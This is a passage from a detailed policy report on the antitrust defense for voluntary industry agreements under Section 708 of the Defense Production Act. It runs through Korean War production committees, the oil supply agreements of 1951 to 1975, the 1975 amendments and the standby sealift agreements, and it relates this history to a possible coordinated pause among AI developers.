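FEMA's 2020 agreement allowed the agency to deactivate one plan and leave the main agreement in place, but the defense did not cover anything participants did under that plan after it was deactivated. A company could withdraw by giving 15 days' written notice and had to stop all activity under the agreement when its withdrawal took effect.

A company that leaves a voluntary agreement still knows what its rivals told it, so FEMA's agreement provided that FEMA would ask the company to isolate the sensitive information it had received and delete whatever the law did not require it to keep. If the company used a rival's figures in a later deal with another competitor, the agreement would not give it an antitrust defense for that deal.

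Subsection (h)(9) requires agencies' rules to end antitrust protection for new conduct when officials modify an agreement, just as when they terminate one. Read literally, this means that even a helpful amendment would end the protection for all participants. FEMA's rules avoid this result by removing protection only from conduct outside the scope of the modified agreement. The Energy Department's rules in the eCFR follow the statute's wording and have no such limit.

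Participants in a modified nuclear agreement could reasonably argue that official approval of the new text gave them new protection, and a court would probably agree. Until that approval takes effect, though, they would be safer stopping work, even on tasks the old agreement covered.

### Breach of contract

A company that cooperates with its rivals may have to break contracts with its customers. Subsection (o), which Congress added in 1991, gives it a separate defense if a customer sues for breach of contract in federal or state court. The company must show that the breach "was caused predominantly by action taken during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement or plan. It must also do all it can to limit the customer's losses.

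Suppose a manufacturer has promised a hospital a million gloves. During a pandemic, an approved plan directs 600,000 of them to another state, and the manufacturer loses the other 400,000 in a warehouse fire. The manufacturer could use subsection (o) for the 600,000 gloves, because the plan was the main cause of that part of the shortfall, but would need another excuse for the rest. It would also have to help the hospital limit its losses, perhaps by finding another supplier.

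The breach-of-contract defense is narrower than the antitrust defense. It covers only actions that carry out an agreement, so a company that cancels a contract while still negotiating the agreement can't use it. It also requires an emergency, which the statute doesn't define, whereas an agreement can begin when conditions only "may pose" a direct threat. An AI developer might therefore join a valid agreement to delay a model and still owe damages to customers if no emergency existed when it withheld the model.

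Subsection (o) also refers only to actions in federal or state court. Many commercial contracts require private arbitration, and a customer could argue that the defense doesn't apply there. The company would answer that Congress wanted to protect the conduct wherever the dispute was heard, but putting an equivalent clause in the contract would be safer.

### Lawsuits and claims that remain

A company with a good defense can still face a long antitrust suit, because a court usually can't dismiss a case at the outset based on a defense unless the plaintiff's own complaint establishes it. Most elements of this defense depend on facts, such as what the companies said to each other and how closely officials watched them. The plaintiff can therefore expect discovery, when each side must hand over documents and its witnesses must answer questions under oath.

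An approved agreement can make it easier to start a suit. Antitrust plaintiffs often lose early because they can't allege enough facts to suggest that rivals made an agreement. Under Section 708, the agreement is generally a public document, and FEMA's 2020 agreement required it to publish the participants' names, so a plaintiff can concentrate on whether a company went beyond the approved terms. Participants must keep records for five years, and those records will help to answer that question, for or against the company.

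The Act gives participants a defense, but the preamble to the Energy Department's 2025 rules states that they receive "immunity", which could lead them to overestimate their protection. If a judge refuses to dismiss the case, a defendant with immunity from suit can often appeal at once, while one with an ordinary defense usually has to wait until the case is over.

Consumer-protection claims are probably the defense's largest gap in domestic law. Class-action lawyers often add claims under state consumer-protection law, or for unjust enrichment (money a company has no right to keep), to an antitrust case about the same conduct. In litigation over generic drug prices, for example, a federal court let both antitrust and consumer-protection claims proceed against manufacturers accused of price fixing.

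Toto and colleagues argue that the defense should cover any state claim that merely substitutes for an antitrust claim, because plaintiffs could otherwise defeat the statute's purpose by relabeling their case. They also argue that federal law overrides state claims that interfere with an approved agreement. A 2015 decision in a case about the drug Aggrenox gives their first argument some support. In it, a federal judge criticized plaintiffs for using a long list of state laws as substitutes for antitrust law.

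The text of Section 708 suggests that the defense does not cover consumer-protection claims. Its definition of "antitrust laws" includes the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition but leaves out the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which is the basis of federal consumer protection. The Congressional Research Service therefore considers it unlikely that the defense's coverage of "similar" state laws extends to state consumer-protection laws. Subsection (o) supports this view, because Congress wrote a separate defense there to protect participants from breach-of-contract claims. Unless Congress does the same for consumer claims, a company should assume that it may have to defend against them.

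Section 708 provides no defense to securities or tort claims either. If an AI developer joined an agreement to delay a model and misled investors about the delay, the investors could sue under securities law. If the participants agreed on a safety test and a model that passed it injured people after its release, those people could sue for negligence. The companies could present the government's approval of the test as evidence that they had taken reasonable care.

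Section 708 also has no effect on foreign competition law. The European Commission, for example, can investigate an agreement among American companies that restricts competition in Europe, and can fine each company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Companies can sometimes defend themselves abroad by showing that their own government compelled them to act, but that would be difficult here because the agreement is voluntary. The public record that helps a company in an American court could also help a foreign regulator prove the agreement existed. Companies that sell worldwide would therefore need separate advice, and perhaps separate clearance, in each major market where the agreement would limit supply.

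## Korean War production agreements, 1950 to 1955

The first companies to use Section 708 made bombers, shells and trucks for the Korean War. They had much stronger protection from antitrust law than companies get today, under a system the government had largely developed during the Second World War.

### Wartime clearance

In the First World War, American industries formed committees that divided orders and agreed on prices without any legal protection. Hugh Johnson, who helped run that mobilization, wrote that officials "simply ignored" the antitrust laws, according to Analytic Sciences' *Options and Cost of Improving Industrial Responsiveness* (1985), a study for FEMA. By 1940, companies could no longer count on officials to ignore those laws. The Supreme Court had just decided *Socony-Vacuum*, and Bernard Baruch, who had headed the War Industries Board in 1918, warned that it left "grave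 doubt" about whether industry committees could get clearance.

In June 1940, Attorney General Robert Jackson promised to protect cooperation that the government's defense commission certified as necessary. The following April, he explained that companies would probably break the law if they made private arrangements for their own advantage, but not if they acted under public direction and for public ends. Industry committees could gather information and give advice, but only the government could ask companies to act, and the Justice Department had to clear the general character of the action first.

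Jackson's promise did not bind the courts, and the Army's chief of ordnance, Levin Campbell, acknowledged that it would not have been a strong defense. In June 1942, Congress put the protection into law. The chairman of the War Production Board could shield companies by certifying that they had acted at his request and in the public interest. He had to consult the Attorney General but did not need his approval.

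The Army used this protection for "integration committees" of firms that made the same weapon. One of the first brought together the seven main contractors for carbines, which are light rifles. Steel mills would not accept small orders for alloy steel, so some contractors had too much and others had none. The committee fixed this by pooling the firms' orders. By June 1943, the Army had 131 such committees.

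### What the 1950 provision protected

The first draft of Section 708 followed the 1942 law. Senator John Bricker of Ohio proposed a version built around "voluntary agreements", a term from a 1947 resolution on inflation, and Congress adopted most of it. Congress also gave the Attorney General a veto, which the 1942 law had lacked. Congress debated little except whether the President should also have to consult the FTC chairman. Bricker thought this would be "needlessly encumbering", but Congress required it.

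Under the final text, an act or omission did not violate the federal antitrust laws if the President had requested it under an approved agreement and found that it served the public interest by contributing to the national defense. This worked like an exemption, although the House committee called it immunity. A plaintiff could still dispute whether the President had requested the conduct, but the text did not make the protection depend on a company's good faith or record-keeping.

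| | Section 708 in 1950 | Section 708 today |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Requested conduct is outside the federal antitrust laws | The company has a defense, which it must prove |
| Permitted purpose | Any objective of the Act, which then included controlling prices and wages | Helping to provide for the national defense |
| Finding before talks with industry | None | Conditions may pose a direct threat |
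| Attorney General's test | Prior approval, with no stated test | No less anticompetitive way to reach the goal |
| Time limit | None, while the Act remains in force | Five years, renewable |
| Public meetings and transcripts | Not mentioned | Required, with exceptions |
| FTC Act | All of it | Only the ban on unfair methods of competition |
| State antitrust law | Not mentioned | Covered |

The 1950 protection was broader on almost every point, but not on state law. A company sued by a state attorney general in 1951 would have had to argue that the federal approval overrode the state's antitrust law.

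The statute left officials to decide how to run the agreements, so the Attorney General set conditions. A full-time government employee had to chair each committee, call its meetings and set the agenda. The committee had to keep complete minutes, and only the government's representative could decide what action to take. Agencies usually showed a draft agreement informally to the Antitrust Division and the FTC and settled objections before asking for approval.

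### The agreements and their numbers

The Justice Department told Congress that the Attorney General had approved 24 agreements by October 8, 1951, and was considering six more. The 24 comprised eleven Army integration committees, five pools of small manufacturers, seven miscellaneous agreements and one classified agreement. The total for the Korean War period reached 77. Excluding the small-business pools, the number in force peaked at 34 in 1952 and had fallen to 22 by 1956.

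A pool let small manufacturers combine their money and equipment to bid for a defense contract that none of them could have carried out alone. The Small Defense Plants Administration, a federal agency, helped pools organize, apply for approval and look for work. In February 1956, the Attorney General reported that pools had had "very little success in obtaining contracts", and that 25 of the 29 approved so far had dissolved. Antitrust immunity protected manufacturers that bid together, but military buyers could still choose a large supplier instead.

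Congress gave the pools their own legal basis in the Small Business Act of 1953. An executive order that October put the new Small Business Administration in charge of the pools already approved under Section 708, according to the notes in the US Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* (2010).

The Army's integration committees covered products such as heavy trucks, tank tracks and cartridge cases. Members exchanged production methods, looked for ways around shortages and standardized parts so that one factory's output would fit another's. The Air Force had similar bodies called production committees, in which a weapon's designer taught other companies to build it.

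The miscellaneous agreements mostly involved companies that did not make weapons. Steel producers agreed to notify the government before raising certain prices, Boston newspapers agreed to save newsprint, and warehouse owners in three cities promised to make space available for military shipments. This group also included the oil companies' agreement of 1951 and a tanker agreement that long outlasted the war.

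### Three rivals build the B-47

Boeing had designed the B-47, a six-engine jet bomber, and completed the first production model in 1950. To get more B-47s sooner, the Air Force also gave contracts to Douglas and Lockheed. The plane was radically different from earlier piston-engine bombers, so both companies needed to learn how to build it from Boeing, their competitor.

At the Defense Department's request, the Office of Defense Mobilization, which coordinated the war economy, proposed a B-47 Production Committee. The Office discussed the plan with the Justice Department and the FTC, and the Attorney General approved it on June 28, 1951. The Defense Production Administrator then asked the three companies by letter to take part. The letters mattered legally because the immunity covered only what the government had requested.

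The plan allowed the companies to exchange "engineering materials and information of all sorts" about the plane. They could also work together on tooling, factory layout, production schedules, material shortages, spare parts, subcontractors and quality control, but the plan did not list prices.

The committee worked full-time from Air Force offices in Wichita, Kansas. An Air Force colonel chaired it, and the companies' representatives had adjoining offices. The committee's decisions bound the companies if the colonel agreed and had the authority to act. Otherwise, a higher official had to approve them. The representatives could make substantive decisions only at formal meetings, but engineers could discuss technical problems at any time. The companies also visited one another's plants.

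The Attorney General ended the agreement in May 1957, after the last bomber of the series had left the factory. In an earlier letter, the Air Force said that the committee had got Douglas and Lockheed into production faster, saved money on tooling and made the three companies' parts fully interchangeable. The letter asked for the immunity to continue, so the Air Force had a reason to describe the committee favorably. Analytic Sciences accepts that information flowed faster but could not measure the benefit. It also argues that the companies might have saved as much on tooling by using the same subcontractors, which might not have required immunity.

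The B-47 agreement was an easy case for antitrust relief. It increased output, and the customer had asked for it and chaired the meetings.

### Lenders agree to hold back

The Voluntary Credit Restraint Program is a closer parallel to a coordinated pause, because its members agreed to withhold something from the market. The government wanted to slow inflation and steer money toward defense production. A bank that refused a speculative loan on its own would achieve little, since the borrower could go to another bank, and an AI lab that pauses alone has much the same problem.

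Bankers suggested the program, and the Federal Reserve convened a meeting with banking and insurance associations in December 1950. After consulting the Attorney General and the FTC chairman, the Federal Reserve Board asked lenders in March 1951 to join. A Board member chaired a national committee of bankers and insurers, which published guidelines. Loans for defense work, farming and essential production were acceptable, but loans for speculation or for buying out a company's shareholders were not. Lenders could take doubtful applications to one of 43 regional committees for advice, but these committees could not force them to refuse a loan.

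The Board could not have ordered the same thing, because the Act allowed compulsory controls only on consumer and real estate credit. The program's chairman also argued that business loans varied too much for a regulation to cover them.

Lending shifted in the intended direction in early 1952, when loans to metal manufacturers rose sharply while loans to other businesses fell. But the government was also restricting building and holding down wages and prices, and the Federal Reserve said it could not isolate the program's effect. Analytic Sciences judges the program effective, partly because its participants thought so. Their opinion is weak evidence, because they were lenders with good reason to prefer their own guidelines to federal regulation.

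In March 1952, members of Congress complained that consumers faced compulsory limits while business borrowers did not. They also objected that bankers seemed to get favored treatment, and that none of the program's leaders represented the public or answered to the President or Congress. The Board suspended the program in May, after 14 months. On June 30, Congress banned any further voluntary agreements to control credit.

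### Criticism and the amendments of 1955

Even supporters of Section 708 worried that it would help large companies at the expense of small ones. Less than three weeks after signing the Act, President Truman warned his war agencies that mobilization could again speed up the concentration of economic power. During the previous war, Tom Clark, then a senior Justice Department official, had said that 100 corporations had gone from producing 30 percent of the country's manufactured goods to holding 70 percent of war and essential civilian contracts.

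Clark's figures compare output with contracts, so they probably exaggerate the change. They also cover all war contracting, and Analytic Sciences found no specific accusations against the wartime committees. The failure of the small-business pools is better evidence that Section 708 did little for small companies, although it doesn't show that the other agreements harmed them.

The Justice Department found clearer abuses in industry advisory committees, which advised agencies but had no antitrust immunity. In October 1950, the department told agencies that government employees must chair these committees and write their agendas. By March 1951, it was complaining that some committees had met without a government chairman, that companies had called meetings and written agendas, and that committees had made decisions that belonged to officials. Voluntary agreements were subject to much the same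 conditions, which also depended on officials for enforcement.

Emanuel Celler, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, argued in 1955 that the immunity had outlived its purpose. He told a Senate committee that rationing and price controls had ended and that the Cold War might last for decades. If Congress kept extending emergency exceptions, he warned, it would repeal the Sherman Act "by attrition". He was willing to keep Section 708 if Congress confined it to military procurement.

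Stanley Barnes, the head of the Antitrust Division, replied that his department kept the number of agreements and participants to a minimum and urged agencies to end agreements they no longer needed. The Attorney General had also withdrawn approval at least twice. But Barnes said that the defense agencies decided whether an agreement was necessary, and that his department only made sure it harmed competition as little as possible. This left Celler's main objection unanswered, since the agencies that judged the need for an agreement were the ones that wanted it.

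Congress kept Section 708 but narrowed it in August 1955. Defense contractors could make new agreements only to exchange technical information, patents, materials, equipment and staff for making military equipment. Existing agreements could continue, but the Attorney General had to review them all within 90 days and cancel any whose harm to competition outweighed its benefit to defense. Neither the credit program nor an agreement to hold back a civilian product could have started under these terms.

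The amendments also required the Attorney General to report on the agreements more often, at least every three months. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Review of Voluntary Agreements Program under the Defense Production Act* (1961) collects four of the Attorney General's early reports, with a gap from December 1951 to April 1954. The committee's *Review of voluntary agreements program under Defense production act* (1956) contains reports dated May 9 and August 9, 1956.

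The decline began before the amendments. Apart from the pools, 19 of 47 agreements had already ended by September 1955. Levin (2025) told Congress in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that other uses of the Act also fell after the war. Military orders had dropped, and planners had begun to prepare for a short nuclear war, in which factories would have no time to increase production.

The Army still wanted to keep its committees. Companies lost their eligibility for membership when their contracts ended, which had happened to 62 of the 82 original members of the committee for artillery and mortar shells. In 1956, the Attorney General agreed to readmit such companies so that they could keep up with new methods and restart production quickly in an emergency. But later that year, the Attorney General reported that only three of the Army's 18 active committees had met in the previous quarter,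 and questioned whether some were still contributing to defense.

In 1969, Congress repealed the limits of 1952 and 1955 to make voluntary credit programs possible again. It also accidentally removed the Attorney General's duty to weigh each agreement's harm against its benefit. The change had little effect, because by 1970 only four agreements were active and two were on standby. One of the active agreements was among oil companies, and suspicion of that industry led Congress to rewrite Section 708 in 1975.

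## Oil supply from 1951 to 1975

The oil companies' 1951 agreement lasted until 1976, with one six-month gap. During two crises, it let rival companies reroute tankers and swap supplies across several continents.

### Replacing Iran's oil

In April 1951, a strike shut the refinery at Abadan, in southern Iran, for several weeks. Abadan could make 10 to 20 percent of the world's aviation fuel, according to Analytic Sciences, and it supplied nearly all the planes that refueled in the Middle East and East Asia. The Petroleum Administration for Defense, part of the Interior Department, proposed that oil companies use the new Defense Production Act to share out the remaining supply. Iran then nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the British firm (now BP) that held its oil concession, and Abadan closed again for much longer. The Attorney General approved the companies' agreement on June 25.

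The companies worked through a Foreign Petroleum Supply Committee, which had an executive committee and five subcommittees. The Attorney General at first objected to having an oil executive as chairman, but accepted this because of the emergency.

Members sent figures on their operations to the oil agency, which used them to work out where supply would fall short. The agency then asked the committee to propose a plan of action, which needed approval from the Interior Secretary, the oil agency and the Attorney General. The first plan, approved on August 2, called in general terms for the companies to produce and refine more oil outside Iran, exchange supplies and pool their transport.

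Oil companies could save a lot of shipping by exchanging supplies. Suppose one company has crude oil in Kuwait and a customer in New York, while its rival has crude in Texas and a customer in Rotterdam. If each supplies the other's customer, both avoid a longer voyage. But they have also agreed on who serves which customer, and without legal protection a plaintiff could call that market division.

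Europe had the worst shortage. The companies sent it Middle Eastern oil bound for American refineries, and officials asked the state regulators who limited American oil production to allow more. Under the plan, the companies moved 33 million barrels into Europe over 13 months, or about 80,000 barrels a day. Iran had been producing more than 600,000 barrels a day, so the figure probably leaves out most of the extra oil the companies pumped in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

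The plan also protected the large companies' business. Roy Prewitt of the FTC pointed out that it let them hold Anglo-Iranian's old markets "against encroachments by outsiders and independents". The major companies refused to market Iranian oil, and Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone who bought it. The plan replaced the missing oil, which made the refusal easier for Europe to bear and increased the pressure on Iran.

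### A grand jury for the same companies

While the government relied on the oil companies, it was also investigating them. FTC staff finished a report on an international oil cartel in October 1951. A Senate committee released it, with deletions, in August 1952, and that month the Justice Department served subpoenas on 21 oil companies, according to the FTC. A grand jury was considering criminal charges over cartel arrangements that dated to 1928.

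Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted some of the same companies to help settle the dispute with Iran. He told colleagues that only the major companies and Anglo-Iranian had enough tankers to move Iran's oil, and that smaller firms could not give "any real help". A Senate subcommittee's history, *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, describes the argument that followed in the National Security Council in January 1953. The State, Defense and Interior Departments called the companies' operations "instruments of our foreign policy" and asked for an end to the criminal investigation. The Justice Department replied that the cartel arrangements were "private treaties" made for profit, and that national security should rest on government decisions.

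President Truman ended the criminal investigation, saying he did so reluctantly and only because General Omar Bradley had assured him that national security required it. The Justice Department brought a civil suit instead. According to Kaufman, a historian of the case, the companies settled it by consent decree.

In September 1952, the Attorney General withdrew approval of the plan of action because the emergency had eased, and the supply committee closed the following January. By April, the Defense Department was pressing for the committee's return because military planners depended on its statistics.

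A new agreement with stricter conditions took effect in July 1953. The committee could meet only when the Interior Department called a meeting, with an official present and an agenda the government had approved. It could not discuss supply problems or recommend solutions unless the Interior Secretary had found that an emergency existed. Even without an emergency, it met about once a week from April 1954 to January 1955 to supply data, mostly for the military.

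### The Suez committee

Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal on July 26, 1956. Much of Europe's oil came through the canal, and tankers that couldn't use it would have to sail around Africa. On August 10, the U.S. government set up a Middle East Emergency Committee of oil companies to prepare in case the canal became unavailable.

Congress had barred new agreements of this kind in 1955 but had let existing ones continue, so officials placed the committee under the existing petroleum agreement. The current version of that agreement dated from May 1956 and was only a few months old. Analytic Sciences calls this version "new" but does not include it in its count of new agreements, and officials evidently treated it as a revision. Neither Congress nor the Justice Department seriously challenged the committee's legality, though a customer suing the companies might have.

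The plan of action gave the companies wide freedom to cooperate. They could:

- use one another's tankers and storage, whoever owned them
- buy, sell, lend and exchange crude oil and refined products among themselves
- change how much oil they produced and refined abroad, in order to relieve the shortage.

The last of these covered cuts in output as well as increases. Its four schedules specified, among other things, which regions would give up oil, who would receive it, and how tankers and pipelines would operate. Seven subcommittees handled the work.

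At the end of October, Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, which sank ships to block the canal. Attorney General Herbert Brownell reluctantly approved the plan, under which 15 American companies would pool their resources. He said it had features he "might well deem objectionable in other circumstances", The Press reported in *U.S. To Help Europe Make Up Oil Loss* (1956). He accepted them because the free world did not have enough tankers to supply Western Europe any other way.

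From November 1956 to March 1957, the affected areas received an average of about 3 million barrels of oil a day, more than 90 percent of Europe's needs. Analytic Sciences also says that the companies transported and distributed about 52 million barrels during the crisis, much of it to Europe. At 3 million barrels a day, that amount would last only 17 days, so the figure probably counts just the oil that the committee redirected. If so, most of Europe's supply would have arrived without the committee, although losing the rest in midwinter would still have caused hardship.

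### Delay and prices

The committee had existed since August, but the government did not activate the committee's plan until the end of November. The State Department's record, the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957, Suez Crisis*, covers the activation alongside the British and French decision to withdraw from the canal zone. President Eisenhower was pressing both countries to leave Egypt, and their need for oil gave him leverage.

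Antitrust review doesn't seem to have caused much of the delay. Brownell had approved the plan by November 15, and press reports that day said the government would probably go ahead once United Nations forces had stabilized the area. Even with every legal approval, the companies could still have been waiting for the President.

Members of Congress complained mainly about prices. They received many letters about the rising cost of petroleum products, and Senators Estes Kefauver and Joseph O'Mahoney opened investigations. Two Senate subcommittees held hearings, which the U.S. Senate published as *Emergency Oil Lift Program and Related Oil Problems* (1957), with an appendix of documents on the committee, oil prices and the civil suit against the companies. The historian Klebanoff, cited by Analytic Sciences, concluded that higher prices seriously weakened European economies by taking money that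 could have been invested.

In 1958, a federal grand jury indicted 29 oil companies for conspiring to raise prices during the Suez crisis, and a judge acquitted them in 1960. Higher prices alone don't prove collusion, because the canal's closure would have raised prices even if the companies had never met. The Suez plan would have been little use to them as a defense, because fixing prices was not among its objectives.

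Suspicion of the agreements long outlasted the crisis. In 1985, a federal court in Los Angeles was still hearing claims that oil companies had fixed prices on the West Coast for decades and contrived the shortage of 1973 and 1974. The plaintiffs alleged that the voluntary agreement had helped the companies collude, or even that the collusion had begun with it.

### From Suez to the International Energy Agency

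The government ended the Suez plan in July 1957, and the supply committee went back to collecting statistics. In 1961, the government added a security subcommittee whose members all held top secret clearances. It studied how much oil the country would have and need in a nuclear war, and examined the military's fuel needs in particular operations, including some in Southeast Asia.

War in the Middle East led the government to declare another oil emergency in June 1967. The companies drew up a plan of action and set up a new committee to carry it out. In October, that committee decided that supplies and refining capacity were adequate, and the plan went on standby.

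The agreement was still in force in October 1973, when Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States. The government does not appear to have activated the agreement's emergency provisions this time. Instead, the United States and other oil-importing countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974. Under its emergency program, members hold oil reserves and share supplies if they lose at least 7 percent of their normal supply.

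The agency had no tankers or refineries, so it needed oil companies to supply data and move the oil. A second voluntary agreement under Section 708 took effect in March 1975 and protected American companies that did this work.

### What Congress changed in 1975

After the embargo, many members of Congress did not trust the oil companies to cooperate in private. Section 708 did little to reassure them because it still let officials choose the safeguards.

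Senator William Proxmire, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, proposed a much tighter law. His first draft allowed agreements only when there was "an imminent or probable danger to the national defense", and only to secure productive capacity in case of an attack on the United States. It also required the Attorney General to certify that defense needs justified an agreement before anyone could develop it.

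Leslie Bray, who ran the Federal Preparedness Agency, objected that this would rule out peacetime agreements and give the Justice Department control over defense policy. Proxmire gave way on both points. The threshold became today's direct-threat finding, and the sponsoring agency kept the power to decide whether the country needed an agreement.

Congress also dropped some useful safeguards between the Senate committee's bill of July 1975 and the final law. The committee's bill, reprinted in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *12/16/75 S1537 Defense Production Act Amendments of 1975* (1975), would have required the Attorney General to publish a report on each agreement's effects on competition. The final law required only a written finding that no less harmful arrangement would serve the purpose. In 1991, Congress made the Attorney General publish the finding, according to the notes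 in the US Code, but it did not restore the report. That helps explain why such findings can include so little detail about the alternatives.

The committee's bill also gave the FTC a veto over the rules for making agreements. Under the final law, the Attorney General only had to consult the FTC's chairman.

The *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1975* introduced most of Section 708's present procedure and replaced the old immunity with a defense that depended on good faith.

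Most of the government disliked the amendments, and only the FTC welcomed the new procedures. The Defense Department thought that agencies would no longer be able to use agreements for orderly planning before a direct threat existed. The General Services Administration feared that the good-faith test would discourage companies from joining. The Justice Department also objected to that test and to having to attend nearly every meeting, but said that the amendments "merely codify" safeguards it already used.

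The Justice Department was right that many of the safeguards were old, but it understated the effect of writing them into law in 1975. Before then, officials could relax a safeguard, as the Attorney General had done with the industry chairman in 1951. Afterward, companies that ignored the safeguards could lose their antitrust defense.

None of the agencies recommended a veto, because the whole Defense Production Act had expired on November 30 and the same bill renewed it. Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 542* (1975) records that the House had agreed to the final text by 404 to 4. President Ford signed the bill on December 16, and the new Section 708 took effect the following April.

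### A separate law for international oil

Six days after signing those amendments, Ford signed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which removed the IEA agreement from Section 708 and governed it separately. Congress had worked on both bills at once and had put oil rules in the defense bill as a fallback, in a new Section 708A that the energy bill would supersede if it passed. For consistency, Congress had also tightened Section 708 for all other industries. As a result, restrictions that it wrote because it distrusted oil companies now applied to makers of rifles and ammunition.

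That law, now 42 U.S.C. 6272, is the "sole" procedure for companies that want antitrust protection for helping with the IEA's emergency program, so they cannot use Section 708 instead. Congress created a separate procedure partly because the IEA's committees included foreign governments, so an American official could not expect to chair every meeting or open it to the public. Some discussions could also damage foreign relations if they became public. At the same time, Congress wanted antitrust officials to watch oil companies more closely than other industries.

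The U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements* sets out the current text of this law, which differs in several ways from Section 708 as Congress rewrote it in 1975:

| | Section 708 in 1975 | 42 U.S.C. 6272 today |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any industry, for defense preparedness | Oil companies helping with the IEA's emergency program |
| Finding of a direct threat | Required | Not required |
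| FTC's part in approval | The Attorney General consults its chairman | It takes part from the start and publishes its views |
| Closed meetings | For classified material or material protected by statute | Also to protect foreign policy, and for the IEA's own bodies |
| Detail in plans of action | Not mentioned | As specific as circumstances reasonably allow |
| Company's motive | The company must prove good faith | The company's opponent must prove a purpose of injuring competition |
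| Breach-of-contract defense | None | For action during an international supply emergency |
| Fixed expiry date for agreements | Two years, renewable | None |

The oil law was stricter about supervision but gave companies a better defense in court. When Congress rewrote the Section 708 defense in 1991, it took a similar approach to motive and contracts.

The separate oil law has a stricter attendance rule than Section 708A. It requires a full-time federal employee at every meeting held to develop or carry out an agreement, even in an emergency. Under 708A, companies could have met without a federal employee during an emergency if officials consented beforehand.

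Companies that share out oil between countries have the antitrust defense only during an international supply emergency, which the President must declare for up to 90 days at a time. Congress later extended the defense to companies that help the IEA coordinate the release of government oil stocks (Justice Department notice, Federal Register, 1998). The law was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026.

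The Federal Energy Administration warned in 1975 that the two bills together would prevent any new international oil agreement outside the IEA's program. Under such a ban, the government could not have repeated the arrangements of 1951 or 1956. Section 708A, which contained the broadest part of the ban, is no longer in force. The exclusion in the oil law covers only the IEA program and petroleum allocation or price controls under the energy act, so Section 708 may again be available for other international oil agreements.

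Officials let the original petroleum agreement lapse on July 1, 1976, rather than make it comply with the new rules.

### The companies' figures

Throughout these years, the government could refuse to approve a plan but had trouble judging whether one was needed. In 1951, the oil agency found the shortages by studying the companies' data, and the companies then wrote the plan to fix them. In 1967, the companies' own committee decided there was enough oil. The Defense Department relied so heavily on the companies' statistics that the government revived the committee six months after closing it.

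The companies could benefit from this even if their reports were accurate. When they reported that Europe was short of oil, officials still had to decide who should supply it and at what price. A smaller company might have been able to fill part of the gap more cheaply, but officials who got most of their information from the large companies were less likely to find that out, and in a crisis they had little time to look.

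The Attorney General's 1953 conditions controlled when the companies met and what they discussed. The 1975 amendments added transcripts and access to records, which could reveal a secret deal or a conversation about prices. But a complete transcript doesn't show whether the supply figures a company presented were accurate.

Congress dealt with that problem more directly in the energy act, which let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine oil companies' books to verify the energy information they reported. Section 708 has no similar provision for independent audits. Officials can inspect the records participants keep about an agreement, but a sponsoring agency may need other legal powers or its own experts to check the facts behind those records.

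Participants also have a reason to want those checks, because their defense depends on active supervision. If officials accept the companies' figures without testing them, a plaintiff can argue that the officials supervised the agreement in name only. An agreement among AI developers would face the same objection if the sponsoring agency relied only on the developers' own tests of their models.

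## Standing sealift and tanker agreements in peacetime

The Maritime Administration, part of the Transportation Department, runs two Section 708 agreements that are usually on standby. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA), shipping companies promise dry-cargo ships to the military, along with containers, terminals and other equipment for moving cargo between ship and shore. Under the Voluntary Tanker Agreement, they promise fuel tankers.

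The military makes these arrangements because it doesn't own enough ships for a large war. In 2020, the general in charge of the U.S. Transportation Command, which moves American forces, said nearly 90 percent of military equipment would go by sea in a major conflict. Kok (2021), in *Tabletop exercise refines Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement activation process*, quotes this estimate and describes how the command would call up the ships.

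### How the military would call up dry-cargo ships

A company chooses whether to enroll a ship in VISA, but an enrolled ship must serve if the Defense Department activates the agreement, according to the Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)*, its summary of the program. Activation comes late in the process. The command first uses the government's own ships and then asks for volunteers, both inside and outside VISA. If too few companies volunteer, it can activate VISA in three stages:

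| Stage | Share of enrolled capacity that a company must provide | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| I | 15 percent | The head of Transportation Command, with the Defense Secretary's approval |
| II | 40 percent | The same |
| III | 50 percent, or all its capacity in the Maritime Security Program if that is greater | The same, but the Maritime Administration allocates the ships |

The percentages are from 2021, and the Defense Department sets the minimums for Stages I and II each year. The percentages are cumulative, so a company that enrolled 400,000 tons of shipping, none of it in the Maritime Security Program, would provide 60,000 tons in Stage I, a total of 160,000 in Stage II and a total of 200,000 in Stage III.

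The Maritime Security Program pays the owners of certain ships in international trade to keep them under the American flag. Those owners have to enroll the ships in VISA and can't withdraw them during the original term of their subsidy contract. Other companies can leave VISA on 30 days' notice, once they have met any obligations from an activation.

In Stage III, the Transportation Department allocates ships under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the compulsory part, according to the current text of the agreement, the Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification* (2024). If Congress let the Act lapse on December 11, the Title I power behind Stage III would end, although Section 708 would remain in force. The government could still requisition ships under a separate shipping law.

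### How much capacity VISA holds

VISA covered 101 ships on April 4, 2026, according to the Maritime Administration's *United States-Flag Privately-Owned Merchant Fleet Report* (2026). Together they could carry 4.26 million deadweight tons of cargo, fuel, stores and crew. Nearly all of the 113 dry-cargo ships in the privately owned American oceangoing fleet were enrolled. About 14 groups of companies operated the enrolled ships. The largest, the American arm of the Danish company Maersk, had 23.

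Sixty of the 101 ships were in the Maritime Security Program, and they made up about 71 percent of the tonnage. Most of VISA's capacity therefore comes from companies the government already pays.

The total is only a rough guide to what an activation would produce. It leaves out barges, which companies can also enroll, and includes three ships on long-term charter to the military, with a combined deadweight of about 55,000 tons. The Maritime Administration's *Application to Participate in the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement* (2025) explains that planners don't count chartered ships toward any stage, since the military already has the use of them. Planners also keep a separate list for barges, tugs and ships that can't reach 14 knots.

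### What companies receive

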